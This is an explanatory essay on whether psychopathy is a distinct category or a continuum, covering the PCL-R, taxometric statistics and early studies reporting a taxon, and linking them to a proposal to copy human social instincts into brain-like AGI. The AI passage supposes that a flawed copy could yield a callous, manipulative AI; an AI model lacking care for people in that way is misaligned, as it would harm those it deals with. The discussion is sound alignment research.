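# Is psychopathy a category or a continuum, and would a flawed copy of human social instincts fail by degrees?

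## Psychopathy, its measurement, and the question of kind or degree

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, impulsivity and persistent antisocial conduct. Psychologists class it as a personality disorder and usually measure it with questionnaires or ratings by trained interviewers. Estimates of its prevalence depend heavily on the measure. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent overall, but only 1.2 per cent on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the rating scale most researchers treat as the standard. Prevalence is far higher among prisoners.

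The disagreement over where psychopathy begins raises the more basic question of whether there is a boundary at all. Psychopaths might be a separate class, set apart from everyone else by something they have or lack, or they might have a lot of something that everybody has a little of. Psychologists have argued over this for decades, mostly with diagnosis, the courts and the search for causes in mind. The question also bears on AI safety, because one proposal for making an advanced AI care about people is to copy the instincts that lead people to care about one another. Psychopathy looks like a natural guide to what happens when those instincts work badly.

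### From Cleckley's patients to Hare's checklist

The modern idea of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), he described hospital patients who did not seem ill. They were charming, reasoned well and showed little anxiety. They also lied, stole for little gain, ruined whatever success they had, and felt no remorse. Cleckley drew 16 criteria from these cases, which combine signs of apparent health (charm, absence of nervousness) with unreliable behaviour and emotional deficits such as an incapacity for love.

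Cruelty was not central to Cleckley's account. The psychologist Christopher Patrick explains in *Psychopathy*, a Noba textbook chapter, that most of the harm Cleckley's patients did was nonphysical and came from impulsive self-centredness, and that some of them had careers as doctors, professors or businessmen. Other writers of the period, who were more interested in crime, described psychopaths as colder and more predatory.

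Cleckley's criteria had no standard scoring method. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, supplied one in the Psychopathy Checklist of 1980 and then in its revision, the PCL-R. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for no, some or pervasive evidence of the trait. The total runs from 0 to 40, and the manual recommends a cutoff of 30 for a diagnosis.

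Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets, which pair up to form two broader factors. *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males* (2024) describes the content of each facet roughly as follows.

| Factor | Facet | Items | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | 4 | Glibness, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| 1 | Affective | 4 | Lack of remorse and empathy, shallow emotion, failure to accept responsibility |
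| 2 | Lifestyle | 5 | Impulsive, irresponsible, reckless and sensation-seeking behaviour |
| 2 | Antisocial | 5 | Antisocial behaviour that starts early and takes many forms |

The two remaining items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, count only towards the total.

The two factors correlate at about 0.5, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, with many exceptions. People can therefore reach the same diagnosis with different mixtures of the two. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) included 178 men with totals of 30 or more. Their Factor 1 scores ran from 8 to the maximum of 16, and their Factor 2 scores from 11 to the maximum of 20, so some owed their diagnosis largely to how they had lived and others much more to how little they appeared to feel.

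### Callousness and antisocial conduct

Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. Sanz-García and colleagues point out that it has separate items for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and criminal versatility. In *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014) list whether such items belong in a measure of personality among the field's unresolved disputes. Some researchers hold that antisocial behaviour is integral to psychopathy, while others consider it only one of the consequences.

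This dispute matters to anyone who wants to use psychopathy to draw conclusions about concern for others. Prosocial motivation means wanting other people's welfare for its own sake, rather than helping them for gain or from fear of punishment. A criminal record is a poor guide to it, because someone who cares a good deal about other people may still steal on impulse or to pay for drugs, and someone who cares about nobody may obey the law to avoid prison. Clinicians have long recognised the first possibility. In the classic descriptions that Lilienfeld and colleagues review, "secondary" psychopaths commit as many crimes as "primary" ones, but clinicians presume them capable of guilt, empathy and love.

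Callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion, are the part of psychopathy that bears directly on prosocial motivation. The term comes from research on children, where these traits can be distinguished quite clearly from bad conduct alone. According to Noba, children who score high only on impulsivity and conduct problems react strongly to stress, and their aggression tends to be angry. Children who also have callous-unemotional traits react less to stress, learn less readily from punishment, and plan some of their aggression. The affective facet is the nearest equivalent on the adult checklist.

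Radecki and colleagues found a related split in adults. They gave 804 imprisoned men two short questionnaires, one on empathic concern (feeling sympathy for people in trouble) and one on perspective taking (the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view), and compared the answers with PCL-R ratings. After adjustment for the overlap between the two questionnaires, higher Factor 1 scores were associated with lower empathic concern, and higher Factor 2 scores with lower perspective taking. Men with PCL-R totals of 30 or more also reported less concern than men with totals of 20 or less. This difference remained after the same adjustment, but the difference in perspective taking did not. These are self-reports from a population that includes practised liars, so the effect sizes call for some caution. Still, the pattern is a reason not to read a PCL-R total as a measure of missing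 concern, because much of the total reflects something else.

### What it would mean for psychopathy to be a kind

Raters cannot observe psychopathy directly, so they infer it from a person's answers, manner and record, which it is supposed to underlie. Statisticians call something inferred this way a latent variable and the observed scores its indicators. Ruscio (2015) describes two possible latent structures for such a variable: individuals may differ along one or more continua, or they may fall into categorically separate groups.

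A taxon is a categorical latent class, and everyone outside it belongs to the complement. The important word in most definitions is "nonarbitrary", which Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) use in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*. Lilienfeld and colleagues speak of "a genuine category in nature". A taxon exists no matter where, or whether, anyone draws a line. A trait is dimensional if people differ on it only in amount.

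Biological species are the standard example of taxa. A large mouse may weigh as much as a young rat, so weight alone will sometimes fail to distinguish them, but the mouse is not partly a rat. Height, by contrast, is a continuum. "Tall" is a useful word, and a coach or a door manufacturer may need to set a cutoff for it, but no natural gap separates tall people from the rest. The extremes of a continuous trait can still be severe, and a person at the far end of a continuum of callousness may be very dangerous.

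The history of the PCL-R's cutoff does not support the idea that psychopaths form a distinct class. Guay and colleagues explain that a score of 30 agreed best, overall, with global judgments of who was a psychopath. Hare thought of the score as showing how closely a person resembled a prototype, and accepted that there were good arguments for using it as a continuous measure. Other researchers have used different cutoffs. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* (2023) gives a range from 25 for ratings based only on files to 30 for ratings that include an interview, and *The Maltreatment–Aggression Link among Prosecuted Males* (2022) applies a cutoff of 25 to German men.

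Measurement error blurs the line further. Among the 4,865 North American prisoners whom Guay and colleagues studied, 927 scored 30 or more. The standard deviation of the scores was 7.9 and the reliability of a single rating was 0.86, which together imply a typical error of

7.9 × √(1 − 0.86) ≈ 3 points.

A man with a 29 from one rater could easily get a 31 from another. None of this is evidence against a taxon, since a conventional and rather blurred cutoff may still fall close to a real boundary. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* (2021) explains that what a cutoff has to do depends on the latent structure. If there is a true category, researchers can look for the score that best separates its members from other people, but if there is only a continuum, they have to justify the cutoff by something outside the trait, such as who needs treatment.

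A second temptation is to plot everyone's score and count the humps, on the assumption that two kinds of people will produce two humps and a continuum only one. The assumption fails in both directions, and human height again supplies the example. Statistics textbooks often state that a histogram of men's and women's heights together has two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked this against American survey data and found that it does not. For two groups of equal size, each with a bell-shaped distribution and the same standard deviation σ, the combined curve has two humps only if the group averages μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy

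|μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ.

Young men in the survey averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches. The combined curve would need a difference of about 6.1 inches to show two peaks, so it has a single smooth one, even though it comes from two distinct groups. The required difference is larger when one group is smaller than the other. If the smaller group makes up 30 per cent of the total, the averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A rare class of psychopaths could therefore exist without producing a visible second peak in the scores.

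It is just as easy to see two groups where there is only one. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 college students standing in rows according to height. The rows form two peaks, even though all the students were men and were measured in stocking feet. Schilling and colleagues attribute the second peak to the chance make-up of the sample. In another class, where male students wrote down their own heights, a spike appeared at exactly six feet, most likely because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up. Psychopathy ratings rest on human judgment throughout, so they are hardly less prone to such distortions than height measurements.

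A better test has to use more information than one total score per person. Taxometric procedures examine how several indicators relate to one another across the range of scores. Researchers have applied them to psychopathy since the 1990s and still use them to study other conditions. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews their application to autism, ADHD and language disorders.

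### From human scores to a copied instinct

A social drive is an innate source of reward or displeasure tied to other people's feelings. The distress that most people feel at the sight of someone in pain is a plausible example, while hunger is innate but not social in this sense. "Social instincts" means the whole set of such drives. Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by the same principles as the human brain, but with a reward function that its programmers write. The reward function marks outcomes as good or bad, and so shapes the system's goals. Evolution produced the human reward function, including the social drives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed finding out how those drives work and building something like them into brain-like AGI.

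A copy of human social instincts made from an incomplete understanding of the brain would probably contain mistakes, and one fear is that a mistake would produce a psychopath. Research on whether psychopathy is a category or a continuum seems to offer some reassurance.

1. Psychopathy is continuous among people. Those with the highest scores differ from everyone else in amount and do not form a taxon.
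2. So prosocial motivation fails by degrees. When something is slightly wrong with a person's social drives, that person cares somewhat less about others and does not turn into a different kind of character.
3. So a slightly wrong copy of the human social drives would produce an AI slightly more callous than a typical person, and not a distinct psychopathic type.

Taxometric studies directly test the claim about people's scores, which is empirical, but the claim about motivation is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure how much people will give up for others and check whether the amounts vary continuously or form clusters. But "fails" implies a causal claim about what happens within one person when a drive is disturbed. The scores compare different people, so using them to support that claim already involves some extrapolation.

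The conclusion about an AI is entirely extrapolation, because nobody has built a brain-like AGI. It depends on the assumption that programmers' mistakes would resemble the variation that genes and upbringing produce in humans. It also depends on small mistakes in the copy causing only small changes in the social drive, and on those changes having only small effects on the agent's choices.

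## How taxometric procedures tell a category from a continuum

The first step of that inference, the claim that psychopathy is continuous among people, rests mainly on taxometric studies. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, originated their method to find out whether people with schizotypy, a liability to schizophrenia, form a distinct class. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (1965), Meehl observed that researchers often have plausible reasons to think the people they study belong to distinct classes, but understand those classes poorly. They have no agreed test of membership, and any single symptom will misclassify many people. Meehl's solution was to examine how the symptoms relate to one another, since two classes and a continuum should produce different patterns. Meehl later wrote in *Bootstraps taxometrics*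 (1995) that whether such a class exists is "not a matter of convention or preference".

### Why mixing two classes makes indicators covary

The method relies on covariance, a measure of how far two scores rise and fall together. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, explains the principle with three indicators that differ on average between men and women: height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal signals. In this example, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity are unrelated within either sex. They covary in a mixed group only because women tend to score higher on both. Someone with a high voice is probably a woman, and so probably has above-average sensitivity.

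The General Covariance Mixture Theorem, which *Comparison of DIMCAT and taxometrics* gives as the basis of the best-known procedure, makes this exact. Let p be the proportion of a sample that belongs to the taxon, and let Dx and Dy be the differences between the averages of the taxon and the complement on indicators x and y. Then

covariance = p·cov(taxon) + (1 − p)·cov(complement) + p(1 − p)·Dx·Dy.

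The first two terms are the covariances inside each class, weighted by the size of the class. The last term is the contribution of the mixture, and it follows from where each class lies relative to the overall average. Members of the taxon score, on average, (1 − p)·Dx above the overall average on x, and members of the complement score p·Dx below it. The same holds for y. Multiplying the two deviations within each class and weighting by class size gives

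p(1 − p)²·Dx·Dy + (1 − p)p²·Dx·Dy = p(1 − p)·Dx·Dy.

Suppose that the classes are two standard deviations apart on both indicators (Dx = Dy = 2) and that x and y do not covary at all within either class. Only the last term is left, and its size depends on the mix:

- p = 0.1: 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36
- p = 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1.00
- p = 0.9: 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.36

If a researcher orders people by their scores on a third indicator, those with low scores will mostly belong to the complement and those with high scores mostly to the taxon. The classes will be most evenly mixed somewhere in between, and the covariance between the other two indicators will rise to a peak there and then fall again.

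A continuum has no mixture of two groups that could change from one score to the next. Two indicators of callousness covary because both depend on how callous a person is, and they do so about equally among low, middling and high scorers. People with the same score on a third indicator still differ in callousness, because that indicator measures it imperfectly. When the trait and the measurement errors are normally distributed, people differ by the same amount at every score, so the covariance between the other two indicators is also constant, and plotting it against the score gives a flat line. If all three indicators correlate with one another at 0.5, for instance, that covariance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 at every score.

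### The four main procedures

MAXCOV (maximum covariance), which applies this reasoning, needs three indicators. The researcher sorts everyone by one of them, the input indicator, and divides the sorted sample into slices, such as tenths. The researcher then calculates the covariance of the other two, the output indicators, within each slice and plots the results from the lowest slice to the highest. The plot should peak if there are two classes and be roughly flat if there is a continuum.

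The peak can fall near one end of the curve. Ruscio notes that in a sample of 10 per cent men and 90 per cent women, people of average height are still mostly women. The most even mix of men and women may lie in the ninth or even the tenth slice of the height range. If it lies in the tenth, the curve rises all the way to its last point, a shape taxometricians call a cusp. A small class of psychopaths should produce a curve like this.

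MAXEIG (maximum eigenvalue) extends MAXCOV to any number of output indicators. It uses overlapping windows instead of separate slices, and each window typically shares 90 per cent of its people with the next. For each window, the researcher puts the covariances among the output indicators in a square table with zeros on the diagonal and finds the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows with the overall strength of the covariances. With only two output indicators, this eigenvalue equals the size of their covariance, so the two procedures measure the same thing. Their expected curves are also the same. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, advise against using one to check the other because their results are nearly always alike.

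MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut" and needs only two indicators. The researcher sorts people by the first indicator, makes a cut near the bottom, and takes the average score on the second indicator for everyone above the cut minus the average for everyone below it. The researcher then repeats the subtraction at higher and higher cuts and plots the differences. By default, the standard software makes 50 cuts and leaves at least 25 people beyond the first and the last. If the sample contains two classes, the difference is largest at the cut that best separates them, so the curve has a hump. A continuum produces a bowl-shaped curve, because a cut near either end compares a few extreme people with everyone else, and people who are extreme on one indicator tend to be far from average on the other. Each indicator can take either role, so the four facets of the PCL-R yield 12 curves,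 which researchers usually average.

Two hypothetical populations show how much the curves can differ. One has two equal classes, two within-class standard deviations apart on every indicator, with no covariance between indicators within either class. The other is a single continuum with normally distributed scores. In both, any two indicators correlate at 0.5, so correlations alone can't distinguish the populations. The values below follow from the normal distribution and are in units of each population's overall standard deviation.

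| Procedure | Structure | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV | Two classes | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| MAXCOV | Continuum | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| MAMBAC | Two classes | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| MAMBAC | Continuum | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The MAXCOV values are for the lowest tenth of the population, a tenth next to the median, and the highest tenth. The continuum's line rises slightly at the ends because those tenths cover a wider range of scores. For MAMBAC, the end cuts separate 2.5 per cent of the population from the rest, and the middle cut divides it in half.

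L-Mode (latent mode) uses factor analysis instead of slices or cuts. The researcher analyzes three or more indicators to estimate each person's position on the one dimension that best accounts for the correlations among the indicators, then plots the distribution of these estimates. Two humps suggest two classes, and one suggests a continuum. Counting humps is unreliable with a single measure such as height, but combining several indicators averages out much of the error. If k indicators each separate the classes by d standard deviations and do not correlate within a class, their sum separates the classes by d√k. Two equal classes need a separation of more than 2 to show two humps. Four indicators with d = 2 give a separation of 4, but three with d = 1.25 give only about 2.2, so even a real pair of classes might be hard to see.

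Meehl wanted researchers to rely on agreement among procedures that use the data in different ways, and ideally among different samples and measures too, rather than on a single procedure. Most of the procedures also estimate the taxon's size, and researchers long took consistent estimates as a sign that the taxon was real. But Guay and colleagues cite a later simulation in which categorical data seldom gave more consistent estimates than continuous data did. They also report that an older goodness-of-fit index distinguished the two structures poorly, since both could score well above 0.90.

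### Simulated comparison data and the CCFI

For decades researchers judged taxometric curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples from idealised data. Real curves are usually messier, and Ruscio and Wang concede that judging them this way gave confirmation bias too large a role. It also gave researchers no good way to conclude that a trait was continuous, because a curve without a peak could come from either a continuum or a real category measured with poor indicators. Ruscio compares this to a significance test, in which failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

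Researchers now address both problems with simulated comparison data. Software builds two large artificial populations, one continuous and one categorical, that copy the real sample's distribution of scores and its correlations. Building the categorical one requires a provisional division of the real sample into taxon and complement, for which Guay and colleagues used a PCL-R cutoff of 30. The software reproduces the scores and correlations within each group and then merges the groups. It draws many samples from each artificial population, each the size of the real sample, and runs the same procedures on all of them to show what curves these scores would produce under either structure. If the two sets of curves look the same, the data cannot show whether the trait is categorical or continuous.

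The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) turns this comparison into a number. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017) describe it as an objective measure of which kind of artificial data better reproduces the real results. The first step is to measure the typical distance between the real curve and the average artificial curve for each structure, over the N points of the curve:

distance = √[Σ(real − artificial)² / N].

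The index is then

CCFI = distance from continuum / (distance from continuum + distance from category).

A real curve scores 0 if it matches the artificial continuum perfectly, 1 if it matches the artificial category perfectly, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

Take a MAXCOV curve with only four points, at 0.24, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22. Suppose the artificial continuum gives 0.25 at every point, while the artificial category gives 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10. The distance from the continuum is √(0.0020/4) ≈ 0.022 and the distance from the category is √(0.0680/4) ≈ 0.130, so

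CCFI = 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.130) ≈ 0.15,

which strongly favours the continuum.

Ruscio recommends averaging the CCFIs from MAXCOV (or MAXEIG), MAMBAC and L-Mode, and drawing no conclusion if the average lies between 0.45 and 0.55. In a test on 100,000 artificial samples, 5.2 per cent fell in this range, and the rule classified 99.4 per cent of the rest correctly. The samples varied widely, but each was either categorical or continuous by construction. The accuracy figure therefore indicates how well the index chooses between two models when one of them is true, which researchers with real data cannot assume.

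Some researchers prefer a wider ambiguous zone, from 0.40 to 0.60, which reduces errors but leaves more results undecided. Interpreting the index also still takes some judgment. In *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues (2025) analysed a questionnaire on the learning goals of about 2,000 secondary-school students. The three procedures gave CCFIs of 0.30, 0.54 and 0.27, averaging 0.37. The averaging rule would make this a continuum, but Stamovlasis and colleagues called it ambiguous because the procedures disagreed. When they analysed each of the three kinds of goal separately, the averages were between 0.24 and 0.28. Psychopathy also has several partly separate components, so a study's result could depend on whether it analyses them together or one at a time.

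Another source of uncertainty is that the cutoff used for the provisional division may be in the wrong place. Ruscio and Wang describe a newer technique, the CCFI profile, that depends less on any one cutoff. The software builds artificial categorical populations, 39 by default, with taxa that make up from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent of the total, and calculates a CCFI for each. If the trait is categorical, the profile should peak near the taxon's true size. A weighted average over the whole profile also distinguishes categories from continua slightly better than a single CCFI.

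### Conditions in which the method fails

Ruscio and Wang list minimum requirements for the data. The sample should include at least 300 people, of whom at least 50, and at least 10 per cent, belong to the supposed taxon. There should be at least two indicators, each with four or more possible values. The groups should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on every indicator, and the indicators should correlate at no more than 0.30 within each group. Strength on one requirement can make up for weakness on another. A single PCL-R item has only three possible values, so analyses of individual items are at a disadvantage compared with analyses of whole facets.

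Indicators must be strong because, in the covariance formula, the height of the peak depends on Dx multiplied by Dy. Halving both differences therefore cuts the peak to a quarter. With Dx = Dy = 2 the largest possible contribution from the mixture is 1.0, with 1.25 it is 0.39, and with 0.5 it is only about 0.06, which random variation could easily hide. A real category can therefore look like a continuum when the measures are weak. The usual check of indicator strength is limited because researchers do not know the true groups and have to calculate the differences between provisional ones. Even good indicators do not guarantee a clear answer. In *Persistently ambiguous*, a taxometric study of suicidal ideation, the researchers dropped two of the five items on one scale that fell short of 1.25, but the results remained ambiguous.

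Correlation within the classes, which taxometricians call nuisance covariance, causes a different problem. If x and y have a covariance of 0.5 within both classes of the earlier example, the three values of 0.36, 1.00 and 0.36 become 0.86, 1.50 and 0.86. The peak remains, but is much less prominent relative to the rest of the curve. If the covariance is 0.6 within the taxon and zero within the complement, the values are 0.42, 1.30 and 0.90, and the curve leans to one side.

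Such correlations are likely in any serious candidate for a taxon. If psychopaths did form a class, some would surely be worse than others, and the worst would tend to score higher on several indicators at once. *A Comparison of the Factor Mixture Model and Taxometric Procedures* (2008) says that these differences in severity violate the taxometric assumption that indicators do not correlate within a class. Ruscio's account is less strict and allows for correlation within both groups. The accounts differ partly because the methods have changed. The older idealised curves depend on low correlations within classes, whereas newer simulated comparison data can reproduce whatever correlations the provisional groups have. The simulated data help only to the extent that the provisional groups resemble the real ones.

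Skewed scores can produce the opposite error, a continuum that looks like a small category. Suppose most people score at or near zero on three ratings of cruelty. People at the bottom of the first rating will mostly be at the bottom of the other two, where their scores vary too little to covary much. Higher on the first rating, scores on the other two spread out and their covariance grows. The MAXCOV curve therefore rises to its highest point at the far right, as it would for a rare taxon, and the two cases are very hard to tell apart by eye.

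Simulated comparison data should help here, since both artificial populations have the same skew as the real sample. Beach, Amir and Bau disputed this in 2005, using data sets they had designed to be difficult, and warned that the comparison could mislead researchers. Ruscio and Marcus reanalysed the same data in *Detecting Small Taxa Using Simulated Comparison Data* (2007) and found that the comparison did identify the taxa, even very rare ones. Ruscio had a stake in the result because he wrote the programs being tested, although the critics had designed the test cases.

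The rarity of psychopathy remains a practical obstacle even if the statistics can cope with it. If, as estimated, 1.2 per cent of adults outside prisons and clinics meet the PCL-R criterion, a researcher would have to interview about 4,200 people to find 50 who did, and those 50 would still fall well short of 10 per cent of the sample. Toffalini and colleagues note that the absolute number matters more than the proportion, so a very large sample can partly compensate. High scorers are much easier to find in prisons, where they are far more common.

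Another limitation of the CCFI, which more data would not fix, is that it measures only which of two models fits better, and neither need fit well. Distances of 0.02 and 0.06 from the artificial continuum and the artificial category give a CCFI of 0.25, and so do distances of 0.2 and 0.6, although the second curve is ten times as far from both. The two models also leave out many possibilities, such as a population with three classes, or a continuum along with a few people whose condition has a separate cause. The software would still return a number between 0 and 1 in these cases. A low CCFI also does not identify the right dimensional model, as Guay and colleagues acknowledge, because it is compatible with one underlying trait or several.

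Lubke and Miller, in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, add that the result of any such investigation depends on which symptoms the researcher measures and who is in the sample. This applies to both taxometrics and its main statistical rivals.

### Latent class and factor mixture models

Latent class analysis, the best known of these rivals, assumes that classes exist. The researcher fits models with two classes, three classes, and so on, and keeps the one that best balances accuracy against simplicity. The basic version also assumes that class membership accounts for all the correlation among the indicators, so the indicators are uncorrelated within each class.

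This makes the method prone to finding classes in a continuum. If a single continuous trait produces the correlations, dividing people into low, medium and high classes will account for much of them, and a fourth class will account for a little more. Lubke and Neale warn that researchers who fit only latent class models to such data may extract too many classes, and that those who fit only continuous models to a mixed population may extract too many dimensions. So finding four "types" of offender by latent class analysis, for example, is weak evidence that the types are separate kinds.

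A factor mixture model allows for both separate classes and continuous differences among the people within each class, so it can represent a class of psychopaths who vary in severity. Researchers can compare models that have only classes, only continuous traits, or both. In Lubke and Neale's simulations, this comparison usually identified the right structure, though its success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people were in each. Factor mixture models require more detailed assumptions about the data than taxometric procedures, which need little more than means and covariances.

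### Samples assembled from two sources

When a condition is rare, researchers can find enough cases by recruiting people with a diagnosis and adding them to a sample of people without one. Methodologists call this artificial admixture. It can create a pseudo-taxon, an apparent category in a trait that is really continuous. Removing ordinary people from the comparison group to raise the proportion of cases in the sample has the same effect.

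To measure how serious the problem can be, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single normally distributed trait with three good indicators and treated the top 1 per cent of people as having a diagnosis. They then drew 1,000 people from this population, added 1,000 more who all had the diagnosis, and ran the standard taxometric software on the merged sample. In all 1,000 repetitions, the results strongly supported a category, even though the simulated trait was continuous. The median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80.

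The error occurs because half the merged sample comes from the extreme end of the trait and relatively few people lie just below it. The sample therefore contains two clusters, even though the population does not. Simulated comparison data do not prevent the error, because they reproduce the sample, including its clusters. Mixture models had the same problem. A two-component model outperformed a one-component model by a wide margin in the merged samples, but the one-component model did better without admixture.

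Published studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders show a matching pattern. Toffalini and colleagues found 14 such studies, containing 85 taxometric analyses. Of the 31 analyses in which admixture was evident or suspected, 20 (65 per cent) indicated a category, compared with 8 of the other 54 (15 per cent). This contrast is weaker evidence than the simulation. All the studies that treated autism as a single disorder involved some admixture, and most of the categorical results concerned autism, so part of the difference could be due to autism itself. The review's conclusions about these conditions, including its finding that ADHD appears to be continuous, do not apply directly to psychopathy.

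Nothing in the simulation is specific to autism, so it would apply equally to callousness if researchers added a group of known offenders to a sample of schoolchildren or community volunteers, as some have done. Its exact figures are for a sample in which half the people came from the added group, and a smaller addition would probably distort the result less. Researchers can guard against this distortion by repeating the analysis within each recruitment source and by checking whether membership of the supposed taxon largely coincides with where people were recruited.

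Another result of the simulation is less favourable to the view that psychopathy is continuous. When Toffalini and colleagues drew 2,000 people from the same continuous population without adding anyone, the median CCFI was 0.47, inside the usual ambiguous zone. Ninety-five per cent of the values lay between 0.40 and 0.58, so a few runs passed the 0.55 threshold for a category. Toffalini and colleagues suspect that the cause was correlation between indicators within the provisional groups, which they doubt anyone can avoid when a trait is continuous. An indicator that separates high scorers from the rest must depend strongly on the trait, and two such indicators will correlate with each other among people on the same side of the cutoff.

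The same difficulty applies to psychopathy, because good measures of callousness as a continuous trait would have to correlate in this way. A CCFI of 0.47 from a well-conducted study is therefore about what a real continuum can produce, but is too close to the midpoint to rule out a category. Readers often lack the information to judge how much this affects a given study. Toffalini and colleagues could establish the correlations within groups for only 7 of the 14 studies they reviewed, and the skewness of the indicators for only 5.

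## Studies that reported a distinct class of psychopaths

Four taxometric studies published between 1994 and 2005 reported a taxon, or distinct class, in psychopathy or closely related antisocial behaviour. Three came from a group of Canadian psychologists that included Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey. The group's theory also gave some reason to expect a category, so its case did not rest on the taxometric results alone.

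### Psychopathy as an evolved strategy

The theory was that psychopathy is a way of life that natural selection has favoured, not a disorder. Mealey (1995) set out the argument in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, using "sociopath" as a broad term that includes psychopaths. She argued that cheating a partner brings a short-term gain, but people avoid known cheats, so a reputation for cooperating is usually worth more over a lifetime. Social emotions such as guilt, shame and affection keep most people cooperating even when they would gain by cheating. These emotions also show in a person's face and manner, which helps others judge whom to trust. Anyone who can fake the signs without having the emotions can exploit that trust.

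This strategy pays only while it is rare. When there are few cheats, most people are trusting and victims are easy to find. As cheats multiply, people become warier. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheat's reproductive advantage over an honest person is

1 − 25q,

where q is the proportion of cheats in the population. The advantage is positive when q is below 4 per cent and negative when it is above, so selection moves the proportion back towards 4 per cent from either side. Mealey put the actual prevalence of sociopathy at 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women, and argued that game theory would lead one to expect low figures of this kind.

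Frequency-dependent selection might produce a separate class, but it does not require one. A cheat who feels guilty and confesses gets neither the profits of cheating nor a good reputation, so people halfway between the two strategies might do worse than people at either end. But the total amount of cheating is the same whether 4 per cent of people cheat at every opportunity or everyone cheats at 4 per cent of opportunities. Mealey listed both arrangements among the ways a population can maintain a mixture of strategies, along with others in which people switch according to circumstances or settle into one strategy during childhood.

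Mealey herself traced the clinicians' "primary" and "secondary" cases to different causes. Primary sociopaths, in her account, cheat consistently because of their genes, whereas secondary sociopaths take up cheating after a deprived or disrupted childhood. She cited as evidence a study of boys at high biological risk of delinquency. Among lower-class boys, those at high risk were seven times as likely as controls to have been arrested, but among middle- and upper-class boys they were 25 and 28 times as likely. Few boys from comfortable homes got into trouble unless they were biologically disposed to it, whereas poverty and poor parenting seemed to be enough for some lower-class boys. Yet Mealey also took the inherited predisposition to be normally distributed, which would make primary sociopaths the extreme of a continuum rather than a separate type.

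The theory therefore makes a distinct class of psychopaths plausible but does not firmly predict one, and finding such a class would do little to confirm the theory. *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), a commentary on Mealey's article, argues that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well.

Laboratory findings gave researchers a second reason to look for a category. Guay and colleagues, who themselves found a continuum, list some of the deficits reported in psychopaths: they are slow to learn which actions bring punishment, threatening pictures heighten their startle response less, and they process fearful faces poorly. A specific biological fault might cause such deficits, and the most convincing taxa are conditions with a specific cause. Guay and colleagues thought this justified the search, though they added that a continuum could explain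 the same findings.

### The four studies

Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994), in *Psychopathy as a Taxon*, studied 653 serious offenders assessed or treated at a maximum-security institution. They scored the offenders on the Psychopathy Checklist from institutional files, and collected further information on childhood antisocial behaviour, adult crime and reoffending. Their analyses, which included MAXCOV, indicated a taxon, or distinct class. Childhood problems also gave evidence of this class, but adult criminal history varied continuously and could not reveal it alone. This difference supports the finding, because a method that turned any count of antisocial acts into a category should have done the same with adult crimes.

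But the taxon appeared only in the Factor 2 items, which cover impulsive and antisocial behaviour. There was no evidence of one in the items on remorse, empathy, shallow emotion and manipulation. If the class was real, its members differed in kind from other offenders in how early and persistently they had broken rules, but there was no evidence that they also differed in kind in how much they cared about other people. The childhood evidence doesn't show this either, because it also concerns conduct and overlaps in content with the checklist's items on early behaviour problems and juvenile delinquency.

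The group next looked for the class among children. Skilling, Quinsey and Craig (2001), in *Evidence of a Taxon Underlying Serious Antisocial Behavior in Boys*, analysed data on 1,111 schoolboys from a large urban area. They used three sets of items, similar in content to the diagnostic criteria for conduct disorder, the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist, and the Childhood and Adolescent Taxon Scale. The group had built the last of these scales from eight items associated with the 1994 taxon. MAXCOV again indicated a distinct class, this time of boys who had already shown serious antisocial behaviour. This study is in some ways the strongest of the four because it used a community sample, not an unusual population of patients, and no offenders were added. Skilling, Quinsey and Craig interpreted the class as the childhood form of lifelong antisociality, but acknowledged that only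 longitudinal research could show whether these boys would keep offending as adults.

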